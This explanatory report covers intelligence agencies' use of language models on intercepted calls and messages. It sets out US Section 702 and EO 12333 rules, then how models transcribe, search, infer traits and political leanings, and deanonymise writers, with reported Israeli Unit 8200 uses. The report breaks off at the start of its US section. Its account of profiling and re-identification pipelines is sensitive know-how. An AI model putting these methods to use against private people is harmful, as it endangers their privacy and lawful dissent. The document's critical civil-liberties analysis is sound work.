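# Military and Intelligence Use of AI to Analyse Private Communications, and the Civil-Liberties Objections

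## What agencies collect, and the rules they collect it under

Armed forces and intelligence agencies hold very large stores of calls, messages and emails, along with records of who contacted whom. They gather this material to track foreign governments, armed groups, weapons programmes and drug traffickers, but they also collect a good deal from people who have nothing to do with any of these. For decades, agencies could store far more than their linguists and analysts could read, so much of it went unread. Large language models allow agencies to process more of this material. These AI systems are trained on very large amounts of text and can read, summarise, classify and answer questions about other text.

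Agencies expect software that can read everything they have stored to find threats they would otherwise miss. Civil-liberties groups fear that the same software will pick out people who lawfully oppose their government. Who is affected, and how, depends first on what agencies have stored and the rules they collected it under. The United States has published more of these rules than most countries.

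The *content* of a communication is what people say or write in it, such as "running late, start without me" in a text message. *Metadata* is information about the communication, such as the fact that one phone texted another at 18:40 from a certain part of town. *Private communications* are calls, messages and emails meant for chosen recipients, which includes a family group chat but not a post on a public page. A *US person* is a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident, or a US company or association. US surveillance law gives US persons more protection than others, so it would protect a Canadian nurse with a green card in Texas more than her cousin visiting from Toronto. *Dissent* is lawful expression, association or protest against a government or its policies, such as joining a march against a war.

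US military and intelligence agencies can obtain an American's data without singling that person out. The person may have written to a foreigner whom the agencies were watching under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). An agency may also have bought the data, or collected it overseas under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that involves no court.

### Section 702, step by step

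Congress passed FISA in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that the executive branch had spied on domestic groups for their political views. The act created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court), which works mostly in secret. Under the original procedure, still in force, the government must show the court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for an individual order when the target is a foreigner abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts the Bush administration's argument that seeking an order for every target used up resources and left an "intelligence gap". Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but collection can continue under a one-year court authorization that lawmakers say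 was issued in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification that names categories of intelligence, not people. The court has approved four: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since April 2025, international drug trafficking. The government also submits written procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching what it collects. The judges check these against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, and sometimes refuse approval. In February 2025 the court turned down the drug certification because two agencies' procedures did not spell out the stricter test for information about US persons, which must be *necessary* to a foreign-intelligence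 purpose and not merely related to it. The court approved an amended version seven weeks later.

To target someone, an analyst proposes a selector, such as an email address or phone number, and must record the facts that support three judgments: that its user is not a US person, that the user is outside the United States, and that the selector is likely to yield intelligence in a certified category. Three analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) review each proposal, and the Justice Department checks every decision afterwards. The law also forbids "reverse targeting", in which an agency targets a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages. NSA complied with its targeting rules at least 99.82 percent of the time from 2021 through 2024, according to *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties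 Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog. That rate measures whether NSA chose permissible foreigners, not how many Americans write to them.

The number of targets keeps growing. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates 349,823 for 2025, up from 291,824 a year earlier. ODNI counted 606 targets, 49 of them US persons, under the parts of FISA that require a probable-cause order. In the larger figure, a target may be one person or a whole organisation, and two addresses count as two targets until the agencies learn that the same person uses both.

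Once a target is approved, the government can compel American communications companies to help. In "downstream" collection, called Prism in the documents Edward Snowden leaked (Fortune, 2023), a provider such as Google hands over the target's communications. "Upstream" collection takes data in transit from the cables and equipment that carry internet traffic, where NSA may capture a bundle of several messages instead of a single email. Until 2017, NSA also collected messages that merely mentioned a target, a practice Congress banned outright in 2024. The same 2024 law expanded the range of companies the government can compel, adding service providers with access to equipment that may carry or store communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

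NSA, the FBI, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) can all see some of the results in raw form, but only NSA and the FBI collect them. NSA is part of the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025, so the military holds the main store. The other three agencies search only the portions they receive. The FBI's portion covers about 3 percent of targets, those relevant to a full national-security investigation it already has open.

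When agencies collect a target's communications, they also capture what the other party says or writes. If that party is a protected person, agencies call this incidental collection. Nobody knows how much of it there is, though the term suggests something minor. In its *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), the US Intelligence Community concedes that it has found no accurate and repeatable way to estimate the rate at which it collects US persons' communications.

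### One email, from capture to query

In an invented case, Anna, a US citizen studying in Ohio, emails Tomas, an adviser in a foreign ministry who uses an American webmail service. She asks for help with her thesis and mentions that she will attend a march on Saturday against her own government's arms sales. The NSA has Tomas's address on its list of selectors under the certification for foreign governments, but nobody has ever targeted Anna.

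The provider hands over her email because Tomas is a party to it. NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) treats it as a foreign communication because one of the two correspondents is outside the United States. If NSA learned that Tomas had moved to Chicago, it would have to stop collecting from him immediately. The message then goes into storage as "unminimized" data, meaning no one has yet judged whether it contains foreign intelligence.

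Minimization rules limit how long an agency keeps information about US persons, who sees it and how the agency shares it. An analyst who opens an email must decide whether it is foreign or domestic, whether it is to or from a target, and whether it contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The analyst must destroy it if it is plainly of no use, but this duty begins only when someone recognises that the email falls into that category. The agency may keep an unopened email for five years after the certification that authorised its collection expires. Because a certification can run for a year, an email collected in its first days can be kept for almost six years. Litigation can extend the period further.

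Software may handle the message in the meantime. NSA's rules define *processing* to include machine operations that identify, label or organise collected data. An operation no longer counts as processing once it shows information to a person, or once it produces information and uses it for investigation, analysis or prevention without a person seeing it. Automatically tagging Anna's email "politics" would therefore seem to count as processing as long as nobody saw the tag and no system acted on it.

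A *query* is a search of communications already collected, using terms such as a name or an email address. If an NSA analyst wants to search message contents for Anna's email address, an NSA lawyer must first approve the term. The search must also meet three conditions that apply, with narrow exceptions, at all four agencies. Its purpose must be to find foreign intelligence, there must be a specific factual basis for expecting to find some, and it must be narrow enough to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. Curiosity about the march would not meet these conditions. A tip that Tomas's ministry is recruiting students in Ohio might, and the search would then return the entire email, including the part about the march. Any resulting report would normally refer to Anna as "a US person", a practice known as masking, unless readers needed her name to understand the intelligence.

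ODNI reported that NSA, the CIA and NCTC together used 7,724 query terms tied to US persons in these searches in 2025. The FBI used 7,413, down from 57,094 two years before. Agencies have not always followed the rules. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties and legal policy institute, told Congress that recent breaches included baseless searches for the communications of protesters, journalists and members of Congress (Goitein 2026).

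The extra approvals depend on the search term, not on whose messages come back. An analyst who searched Tomas's correspondence for everything about arms sales would not be naming an American. The search would have to meet the general test, but apparently none of the added rules for US persons, and it could still return Anna's email.

### Collection abroad, and data for sale

If NSA had copied the same email from a cable overseas without compelling an American company to help, Section 702 would not have applied. Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, governs most US intelligence collection outside FISA and makes NSA the lead agency for intercepting communications. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, points out that the order has no counterpart to FISA's court authorization or probable-cause requirement. The order rests on the president's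 own authority. POGO grants that this once made sense, because the CIA would not have asked a judge in East Berlin for a warrant, and operations against particular targets abroad were unlikely to sweep in many Americans.

Global networks weakened that assumption, because an American's email can now pass through or be stored in another country even if its author never leaves home. The *Fact Sheet* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, lists phone locations, email address books and contact lists among the data agencies have collected overseas under the order. Mark Jaycox, in a law-journal primer (2021), cites an estimate of more than 1.8 billion emails a month for a single programme and describes the use of such data to map Americans' social networks. His account draws on leaks, declassified files, legislative inquiries and news reports,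 so it is partial and may be out of date. ODNI publishes a yearly count of targets for Section 702 but not for the order.

Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, places some limits on both kinds of collection. It requires that interception be necessary and proportionate, and it lists twelve legitimate objectives and four prohibited ones, including suppressing dissent. A later president can revoke the order.

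An agency can buy data about people from brokers without intercepting communications or compelling a company to produce the data. Data bought this way is called *commercially available information*. The *FISA Terms Glossary* (2026) from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, lists browsing history, phone records, card and bank activity, private messages and location history among the personal data at issue. Anna's email shows only that she planned to march, but a broker's location file could show that her phone was at the march.

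### What the agencies say the data is for

The agencies' case for Section 702 starts from the fact that many of the foreigners they want to follow use American email and phone services. Compelling providers to hand over communications is quick, and it is often the main or only source of intelligence where other methods would be very dangerous or costly. According to the Intelligence Community, Section 702 information appeared in 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 and in 24 percent of NSA's intelligence reports. More than 90 percent of the disruptions of synthetic drug trafficking that the CIA enabled that year relied on it "in some way". PCLOB's staff concluded that since 2023 it had also helped to capture terrorists and defend critical infrastructure against cyberattack.

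Agencies defend searches for Americans on similar grounds. The FBI can search foreign hackers' messages for a company's name and warn the company that it is a target. A search can also show that a traveller merely shares a name with a terrorist, so investigators can leave the traveller alone. PCLOB's staff wrote that such searches had helped avert threats to human life, though the public version of their report omits much of the classified detail.

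The percentages measure how widely agencies use the material, not what they would have missed without it, and "in some way" could cover anything from a decisive lead to a passing detail. The staff report is also weaker because the board had one member left and never voted on it, and critics in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) dismissed it for that reason. Even so, a source used in well over half of the president's daily briefing articles is plainly not marginal.

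In 2014 PCLOB, with all its seats filled, unanimously judged Section 702 "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because it does not allow comprehensive monitoring of any US person and bars NSA from deliberately acquiring a message known to be solely among people inside the country. This protects Anna, whose emails to fellow marchers in Ohio should not be in the Section 702 store. The protection is weaker for people whose politics involve regular contact with foreigners, such as exiles, campaigners against a foreign war or reporters with sources overseas. The board's reasoning also covered only Section 702, not what agencies gather under Executive Order 12333 or buy from brokers.

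## How language models analyse calls and messages

A language model works on text, so software must first turn the sound of a phone call into words. Software also translates the words if necessary, picks out names and places, and files the result where analysts can search it. Agencies black out most of what they publish about their tools. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, draws on the legible parts of NSA and CIA documents to argue that the closest public equivalent is a web search engine with a built-in language model. That is an inference, but a reasonable one, since anyone searching an enormous store of text faces much the same problems.

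### From sound to text

Speech recognition comes first, and it is often the weakest step. Engineers measure it by word error rate, which is the number of words the software substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "I'm not going on Saturday" and the transcript reads "I'm now going on Saturday", one word in five is wrong, which gives an error rate of 20 percent and reverses the meaning.

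Speech-recognition software now transcribes clear English very well. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a continuing comparison of speech recognisers. By March 2026, the best system for short clips got about 5 percent of words wrong, and the best for longer recordings, such as interviews and earnings calls, got about 7 percent wrong. Error rates vary a good deal by speaker, though. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), one recogniser averaged 9.9 percent on thirteen people talking spontaneously, but its rate ranged from 3 percent for one speaker to 32 percent for another.

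Dialect matters even more. In *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026), the Dubai company EchoNova AI tested its own Arabic speech recogniser against eleven others on 120 hours of speech. The lowest error rates were 5.6 percent on the standard Arabic of news and official documents, about 20 percent on Syrian speech and 23 percent on Lebanese. For *Almieyar* (Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues, 2026), people described pictures in 17 dialects, and the best of twelve systems got a third of the words wrong on Levantine speech, which includes Palestinian. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of these errors are only variant spellings and the figures overstate how much meaning is lost. A transcript with a fifth of its words wrong can still show what a call was about, but it is a poor basis for deciding what someone promised to do.

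Transcripts in a foreign language then need translating. Software can translate all of them. Some models also handle many languages at once, so an analyst can instead search in English and translate only the results. Either way, mistakes in the transcript carry over into the translation. If the software transcribed "not going" as "now going", the translation will read fluently and give no sign that the speaker said the opposite.

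A model can also pull out people, places, dates and phone numbers and put them in a table. It might record two people, a day and an event from the email in which Anna, the invented student, told the foreign official Tomas about a march. With older tools, analysts had to sort material into categories like these before analysing it, according to *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security. Language models can start from the raw text.

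### Searching for words and searching for meaning

A keyword index, like the index at the back of a book, lists every word in the archive and the messages that contain it. A search for "protest" returns the messages listed under that word. This is fast and easy to check, but it misses messages that express the same idea in other words.

Semantic search compares meanings instead. A language model converts each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about, and places texts with similar meanings close together. When an analyst types a query, the model converts that into numbers too, and the system returns the messages whose numbers are closest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists together number by number, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of the two lists:

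similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query and d is the message. For most text the score falls between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (same meaning).

Suppose an archive holds three messages, and each embedding has only two numbers. The first measures how much the text concerns demonstrations, and the second measures how much it concerns fines and paperwork. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which have a meaning anyone can name. An analyst runs a keyword search for "protest" and a semantic search for "people planning to join a demonstration", which has the embedding (0.9, 0.1).

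| Message | Keyword search | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The protest starts at noon by the town hall." | Found | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.99 |
| "Bring the banner and good shoes, we'll be walking for hours." | Missed | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.94 |
| "I'm going to protest this parking fine." | Found | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.32 |

The keyword search misses the marcher with the banner and wrongly finds the motorist. The semantic search gets both right, but somebody has to decide whether a similarity score of 0.94 is close enough, and the message about the banner could have come from a football supporter on the way to a parade. It is also harder for an analyst to check a similarity score than to check whether a message contains the word "protest". Modern search engines usually run both searches and merge the results, using indexes built in advance. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed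 Queries*, the CIA's tool also seems to process data as it arrives, before anyone queries it.

Classification attaches a label to each message. Older classifiers learned each label from many hand-labelled examples. A language model needs only a description, such as "the speaker plans to attend a demonstration", so an analyst can look for something else by writing a new sentence. The model can return a yes or no with a confidence score.

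An analyst can also ask the archive a question in plain English. The system searches for relevant messages and passes the best matches, along with the question, to the model, which writes an answer. For example, the answer to "What are Tomas's student contacts doing this weekend?" might be that one of them is going to a march, with a link to Anna's email. The model works only from the messages the search returned. It can misread them or add something that none of them contains, so a careful analyst opens the originals.

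### Inferring what a writer never stated

Analysts had software for mapping connections long before language models. Just Security cites a tool from the data-analysis company Palantir that US immigration officers used to link records across government and commercial databases. Such tools typically match records that share an identifier, such as a name or phone number, and extract little information from the text itself. Language models can infer traits that a writer never mentioned, identify an unnamed writer, and search an archive for everyone with a given trait.

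*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first large test of trait inference, tested whether nine language models could infer eight traits, including age, income, location and relationship status, from 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at a hundredth of the cost of human readers and 240 times their speed. In one example, the writer complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers determined the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal these traits, and did not test for political views.

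In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 3,511 users of the debating site Debate.org who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose party the researchers inferred from popular comments in partisan forums. They asked GPT-4o and a smaller open model to guess each person's party from what that person had written elsewhere. They scored the guesses by F1, which combines how often a model was right when it named a party with what share of that party's supporters it found. Random guessing would score about 0.5. On posts about subjects other than politics, GPT-4o scored 0.685 for Debate.org users and 0.799 for Reddit users. It did not do much better on political posts, scoring 0.750 and 0.829.

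Posts about religion, economics and health revealed more about people's political leanings than posts about sport or music did. Words such as "Tesla" and "boomer" were also revealing. The researchers then removed anything that looked political, in case such content had slipped into the supposedly neutral posts, and accuracy stayed about the same when they repeated the test.

On single texts from Debate.org, GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than conventional classifiers (0.647 against 0.612), but unlike them it needed no labelled examples. Its scores also rose when the researchers combined its predictions across many texts by the same person. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better. The test was easier than real life because it included only people who were fairly open about their politics and allowed only two answers, whereas opposition to a war or a government often cuts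 across parties.

Writers can do little to guard against a model's inferences if they cannot tell which parts of their text reveal something about them. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, showed snippets of text to 240 Americans and asked what a model could infer from them. The participants did only a little better than chance.

### Naming an unnamed writer

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with people about how they use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists described published work and gave them to a language model that could search the web. The model traced six to specific publications, and each interview took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some were dissertations, which identified the scientist because they have a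 single author. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran their own system on 33 scientists from Anthropic's interviews and identified nine, with two wrong guesses.

Lermen and colleagues also tested whether a model with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers first removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The model named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

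In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised each account as a short biography. The system converted the biographies into embeddings and shortlisted the 100 closest to each LinkedIn profile. One model then chose the most likely candidate, or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of proposed matches were correct, the system found 45 percent of the people. An older method, designed for structured data such as film ratings, found 0.1 percent.

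These experiments relied mainly on the substance of people's writing (jobs, places, projects and opinions), although Just Security describes models as identifying people from both substance and style. This makes disguise harder, because writers can change their punctuation more easily than facts about their lives, such as their careers.

The success rates depend heavily on who is in the sample. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are making little effort to hide, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their figures probably overestimate how many ordinary pseudonymous users they could find. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. A separate count in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reached 53. Wen and Li then built 822 artificial interviews around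 real people who had hosted public question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The best models identified the person in 47 to 48 percent of these. The gap is at least partly due to how much information about each person is on the public web, which makes a union organiser with a website much easier to find than a member who has never posted anything.

Language models can often identify people who are easy to find even after names are removed. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews that models had been able to identify, and at least one model still identified 85 percent of them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models to build profiles from public sources, starting with little more than a person's name and workplace. Each profile took no more than ten minutes and cost under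 three dollars, and more than 90 percent of the facts were correct.

### Starting from a trait instead of a name

An analyst with older tools would usually start from Tomas's address and find Anna because she wrote to him. With a language model, the analyst could start from "students who oppose arms sales" and get a list of people that includes Anna, even if nobody had any reason to look at her before. The Just Security article acknowledges that this may well be useful for ordinary intelligence work. An agency could look for people discussing how to get a nerve agent without knowing their names. But an analyst could also ask "Who is likely to take part in an ICE protest?", which is one of the article's examples.

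Ranking people this way requires little beyond the classification already described. The system labels every message, combines each person's labels and sorts people by score. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of combining labels and usually got the best results by keeping only the model's most confident predictions. On the non-political Debate.org posts, this meant using about 30 percent of each person's texts. A few revealing messages can therefore be enough to classify someone, even if most of their messages reveal little.

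The evidence here is less direct than for the other two abilities. Lee and colleagues sorted roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. An agency searching for protest organisers would be looking for a few people among a great many, and in that case even a fairly accurate system can produce more false matches than true ones.

### Why phone calls are harder, and sometimes easier

None of these studies used intercepted calls. People writing on a forum explain themselves because they are talking to strangers, but two friends on the phone can say "same place as last time", which gives a model no details to analyse. Speech recognisers also tend to get unusual names and technical terms wrong, and those are the sort of details that identified the interviewed scientists. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) comes closest to testing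 a conversation. In it, a model inferred an average of nine personal traits from each of 240 conversations, and its first guess was right for 76.5 percent of the traits. But those conversations were artificial, and they were about mental health, which people have to talk about themselves to discuss.

In other ways an agency has an easier job than the researchers did. A phone number often leads straight to a name, and software can compare the voice in a recording with voices in other recordings. Agencies may also hold years of a person's calls, and having more material makes identification much easier. When Lermen and colleagues used comments about films to match Reddit users, they identified 3 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both sets of comments and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The published accuracy figures could therefore be too high or too low for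 intercepted speech, and nobody outside the agencies can say which.

### What it would cost to read everything

As an illustration, suppose an agency records one million three-minute calls an hour, a figure suggested by press reports about an Israeli archive of Palestinian calls. That makes 24 million calls a day, or 1.2 million hours of audio. Listening to all of it would take 150,000 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. At an assumed wage of $100 a day, they would cost $15 million a day.

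Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A three-minute call in English comes to about 600 tokens, so a day's 24 million calls would come to about 14.4 billion. If a cheap model cost 10 cents per million tokens, processing every call once would cost $1,440 a day. At a dollar per million, it would cost $14,400.

Those prices leave out transcription, which could cost more than the reading. Srivastav and colleagues timed speech recognition models on a single Nvidia A100, a chip that data centres use for AI. On long English recordings, one of Nvidia's models ran about 1,000 times faster than real time, and OpenAI's Whisper Large v3, which covers 99 languages, ran about 69 times faster. At those speeds, transcribing 1.2 million hours of audio a day would take between 50 and 730 chips. If each chip cost two dollars an hour to rent, the bill would be roughly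 $2,400 to $35,000 a day. These estimates also leave out translation, storage, secure buildings, the text the model writes and any second reading. Arabic often takes more tokens than English to say the same thing, which would make it more expensive to read.

The largest omission is probably the people who check the results. If the model flagged 1 percent of calls, analysts would have to listen to 240,000 a day, which would take 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Fifteen people could do this if the model flagged one call in 10,000. An agency would have a strong reason to set a high threshold for flagging calls, or to act on some flags without listening to the call.

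Without the software, the agency would have left nearly all of those calls unheard. No agency would have hired 150,000 people to listen to them, so the almost $15 million a day is not a real saving.

### What encryption hides

A language model can analyse a call or message only if the agency can read or hear it. End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use by default, scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. An agency that copies such a message from a cable, or orders the company to hand it over, gets data that neither a person nor a language model can read. Ordinary phone calls, text messages and most email do not have this protection.

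The encryption protects content only while it travels. An agency can still hack or seize a phone at either end, obtain a backup stored without the same protection, or get the message from a recipient. The company running the service can usually see which accounts contact each other, when, and from what internet address, though some services keep less of this information. Such metadata can be enough to act on. Just Security quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, as saying "we kill people based on metadata".

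Metadata comes as lists of numbers and times, which older link-analysis software handles well. Language models improve on those tools most when analysing content, which encryption hides. Encryption does not affect what apps record on the phone, so a broker could still sell the location history of someone who sends every message through Signal.

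## What is known of actual use in Israel, the United States and Britain

Tests on forum posts and interviews show what language models can do with text, but not whether agencies run them on intercepted calls and messages. Agencies publish little about that. Official documents and companies' admissions about their own customers are the hardest evidence to dismiss. Named officials are accountable for what they say, but they choose what to leave out. Anonymous insiders may know the most, but outsiders cannot check their accounts or their motives. The most detailed evidence concerns Israel, and much of it comes from such insiders.

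### An Arabic model built from intercepted calls

Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, intercepts communications much as the NSA does for the United States. In March 2025 three unnamed Israeli security sources confirmed that the unit was building a large language model from Palestinians' conversations, according to *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian. The Guardian's version, which appeared in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, mentions text messages as well as phone calls.

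A single anonymous source told the reporters that the unit had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Nobody has said how much of the text came from intercepts. If a three-minute call contains about 450 words, 100 billion words would equal some 220 million calls. The reporters write only of "millions" of conversations, so much of the text may have come from elsewhere, or the 100 billion figure may be imprecise.

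Two named sources have confirmed that the project exists. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who introduced himself as its lead, described it at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. He said his team had tried to gather all the Arabic data the Israeli state had ever held. He may have exaggerated for an audience of engineers, but he was speaking publicly about his own work. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during reserve duty.

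Sayedoff said the army set up a team to explore the technology when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The team imagined software agents that would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict who the next terrorist would be. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an offline network. Another obstacle was that the models then available handled standard Arabic but not the dialects people speak at home, a weakness that still shows up in speech-recognition tests. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, reservists who worked at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft brought expertise the unit had lacked. Google told the reporters that its employees' reserve duty had nothing to do with the company.

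To train such a model, the unit needed conversations that no intelligence officer would otherwise want. One security source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say they were waiting outside the school. The call is useless as intelligence, but the source called it "gold" for training because so little everyday spoken Arabic exists online. An agency building such a model therefore has a reason to keep ordinary people's calls. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was taking highly personal information from people suspected of nothing and using it to build a tool that might later be used to cast suspicion on them.

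### Smaller models and arrests in the West Bank

Unit 8200 already had smaller language models when it began building the large one. They sort intercepted material, transcribe Arabic speech, translate it into Hebrew and speed up keyword searches. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said the army uses them to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One source described a model that picks out people whose words suggest "troublemaking", and said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during raids on West Bank towns.

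Intelligence sources said these tools had made arrests significantly more frequent. They said commanders who know no Arabic used to depend on translations from Unit 8200's language centres, but can now read raw intercepts in Hebrew and choose suspects from a growing list. One source said the army sometimes arrests people only because a division commander has asked for 100 arrests a month. Several sources said a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, in which the army holds someone for six months at a time without charge or trial, on evidence it does not disclose.

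This explanation is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The sources gave no arrest figures from before and after the tools arrived, and the war that began in October 2023 would probably have increased arrests anyway. The sources were also less worried about accuracy than about scale. If commanders need only a vague suspicion, a model that interprets everyone's calls correctly can still give them grounds to suspect a very large number of people.

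The army would not answer specific questions. Its spokesperson said only that professionals using such tools follow a rigorous process to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. The statement neither confirms nor denies that the army flags people for "troublemaking", and it does not address the sources' concern about scale.

An intelligence source who had followed the work closely said, "I can track human rights activists," and added that the tools could also be used to monitor Palestinian building in Area C, the part of the West Bank under full Israeli control. The source was describing what an officer could do, and gave no example of an activist the unit had actually tracked this way.

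More than a decade ago, former Unit 8200 soldiers testified that they had monitored civilians with no links to armed groups, looking for debts, illnesses or sexual orientations that could be used for blackmail. They also admitted tracking political activists. Because the soldiers were describing their own work, their testimony is better evidence of surveillance of dissent than anything in the reports about language models, although the surveillance they described took place before large language models existed.

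### The archive on Microsoft's servers

In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The archive holds millions of recorded calls from Gaza and the West Bank, according to the summary in Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). Sources inside the unit said the army had used the calls to research and identify bombing targets in Gaza. They said it had also used them to blackmail and detain people in the West Bank, and to justify killings there after the fact.

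Microsoft's response makes the archive the best-supported part of the Israeli case. In May 2025, before the Guardian's story appeared, the company said a review had found no evidence that its cloud and AI products had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. In September it said a new review had "found evidence that supports elements of the Guardian's reporting", and it cut off some of the services. A company has little reason to admit this about a customer unless it is true. But "elements" is vague, and the statement does not confirm what the sources said about blackmail, detention or killing.

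The admission also does not show that a language model analysed the calls. Microsoft disabled some AI services along with the storage, which suggests that the military was using both, but it did not say in its statement what the AI was for. Unit 8200 could have trained its Arabic model on calls from the archive, since it controlled both, but no published account establishes that it did.

### Whether the large model is in use

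+972 Magazine reported that the unit was still training the large model in the second half of 2024, and that it was unclear whether it had been deployed. In spring 2025 the New York Times described a chatbot already in use. The newspaper had interviewed nine Israeli and American officials, according to Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*. The chatbot, built on an Arabic language model, analysed text messages, social media posts and other material. After Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, in September 2024, the unit used it to analyse reactions across Arabic-speaking countries.

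The two accounts are consistent if the unit used an early version while it continued training, though neither says so. The chatbot was useful but unreliable. It missed recent slang, so officers who specialised in dialects had to refine it, and it sometimes gave wrong answers, such as pictures of pipes instead of weapons. An Arabic model of this kind was therefore in use by late 2024. Its only documented task, however, was gauging opinion abroad, which is very different from choosing whom to arrest in Hebron.

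The same reporting contains the army's best example of AI applied to a private call, although the tool was not a language model. In October 2023 Israeli intelligence was intercepting calls by Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander whom Israel considers central to planning the October 7 attack, but could not tell where he was. Software analysed sounds on the calls, such as airstrikes and sonic booms, to estimate his location. According to Ynetnews, an airstrike then killed him and about 50 other Hamas members. Human rights organisations later reported more than 125 civilian deaths. Officers have since used the tool to look for hostages. Few people would object to that use, but the Biari strike shows that locating a target correctly does not prevent civilian deaths.

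How much officers check a machine's suggestions also matters. The Israeli army used a program called Lavender, which is also not a language model, to list tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. +972 Magazine's sources said the army knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were wrong, yet human approval was little more than a "rubber stamp". Someone could be detained over a mistranslated joke if officers treat a chatbot's answers the same way.

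In 2026 the public argument was mainly about bombing. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI supplied targets faster than officers could judge them, and notes that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. Ben Daniel also contributed to the 2025 investigation of the Arabic model, so the essay does not independently confirm that investigation's findings. The film *NAZA*, named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, revived the same criticism. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *The technology at the centre of the NAZA storm*, a Hebrew article for the news site Ynet, that the army firmly rejects the film's claim that the army approved strikes expected to kill hundreds of bystanders. The Arabic model's current use is apparently still secret.

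### The United States

American agencies and their suppliers have said openly that they use language models, but have said very little about what data the models process. The closest official evidence is in documents about the NSA and CIA search tools that the FISA Court has reviewed, but the government has redacted these documents so heavily that readers cannot tell whether the tools contain a language model.

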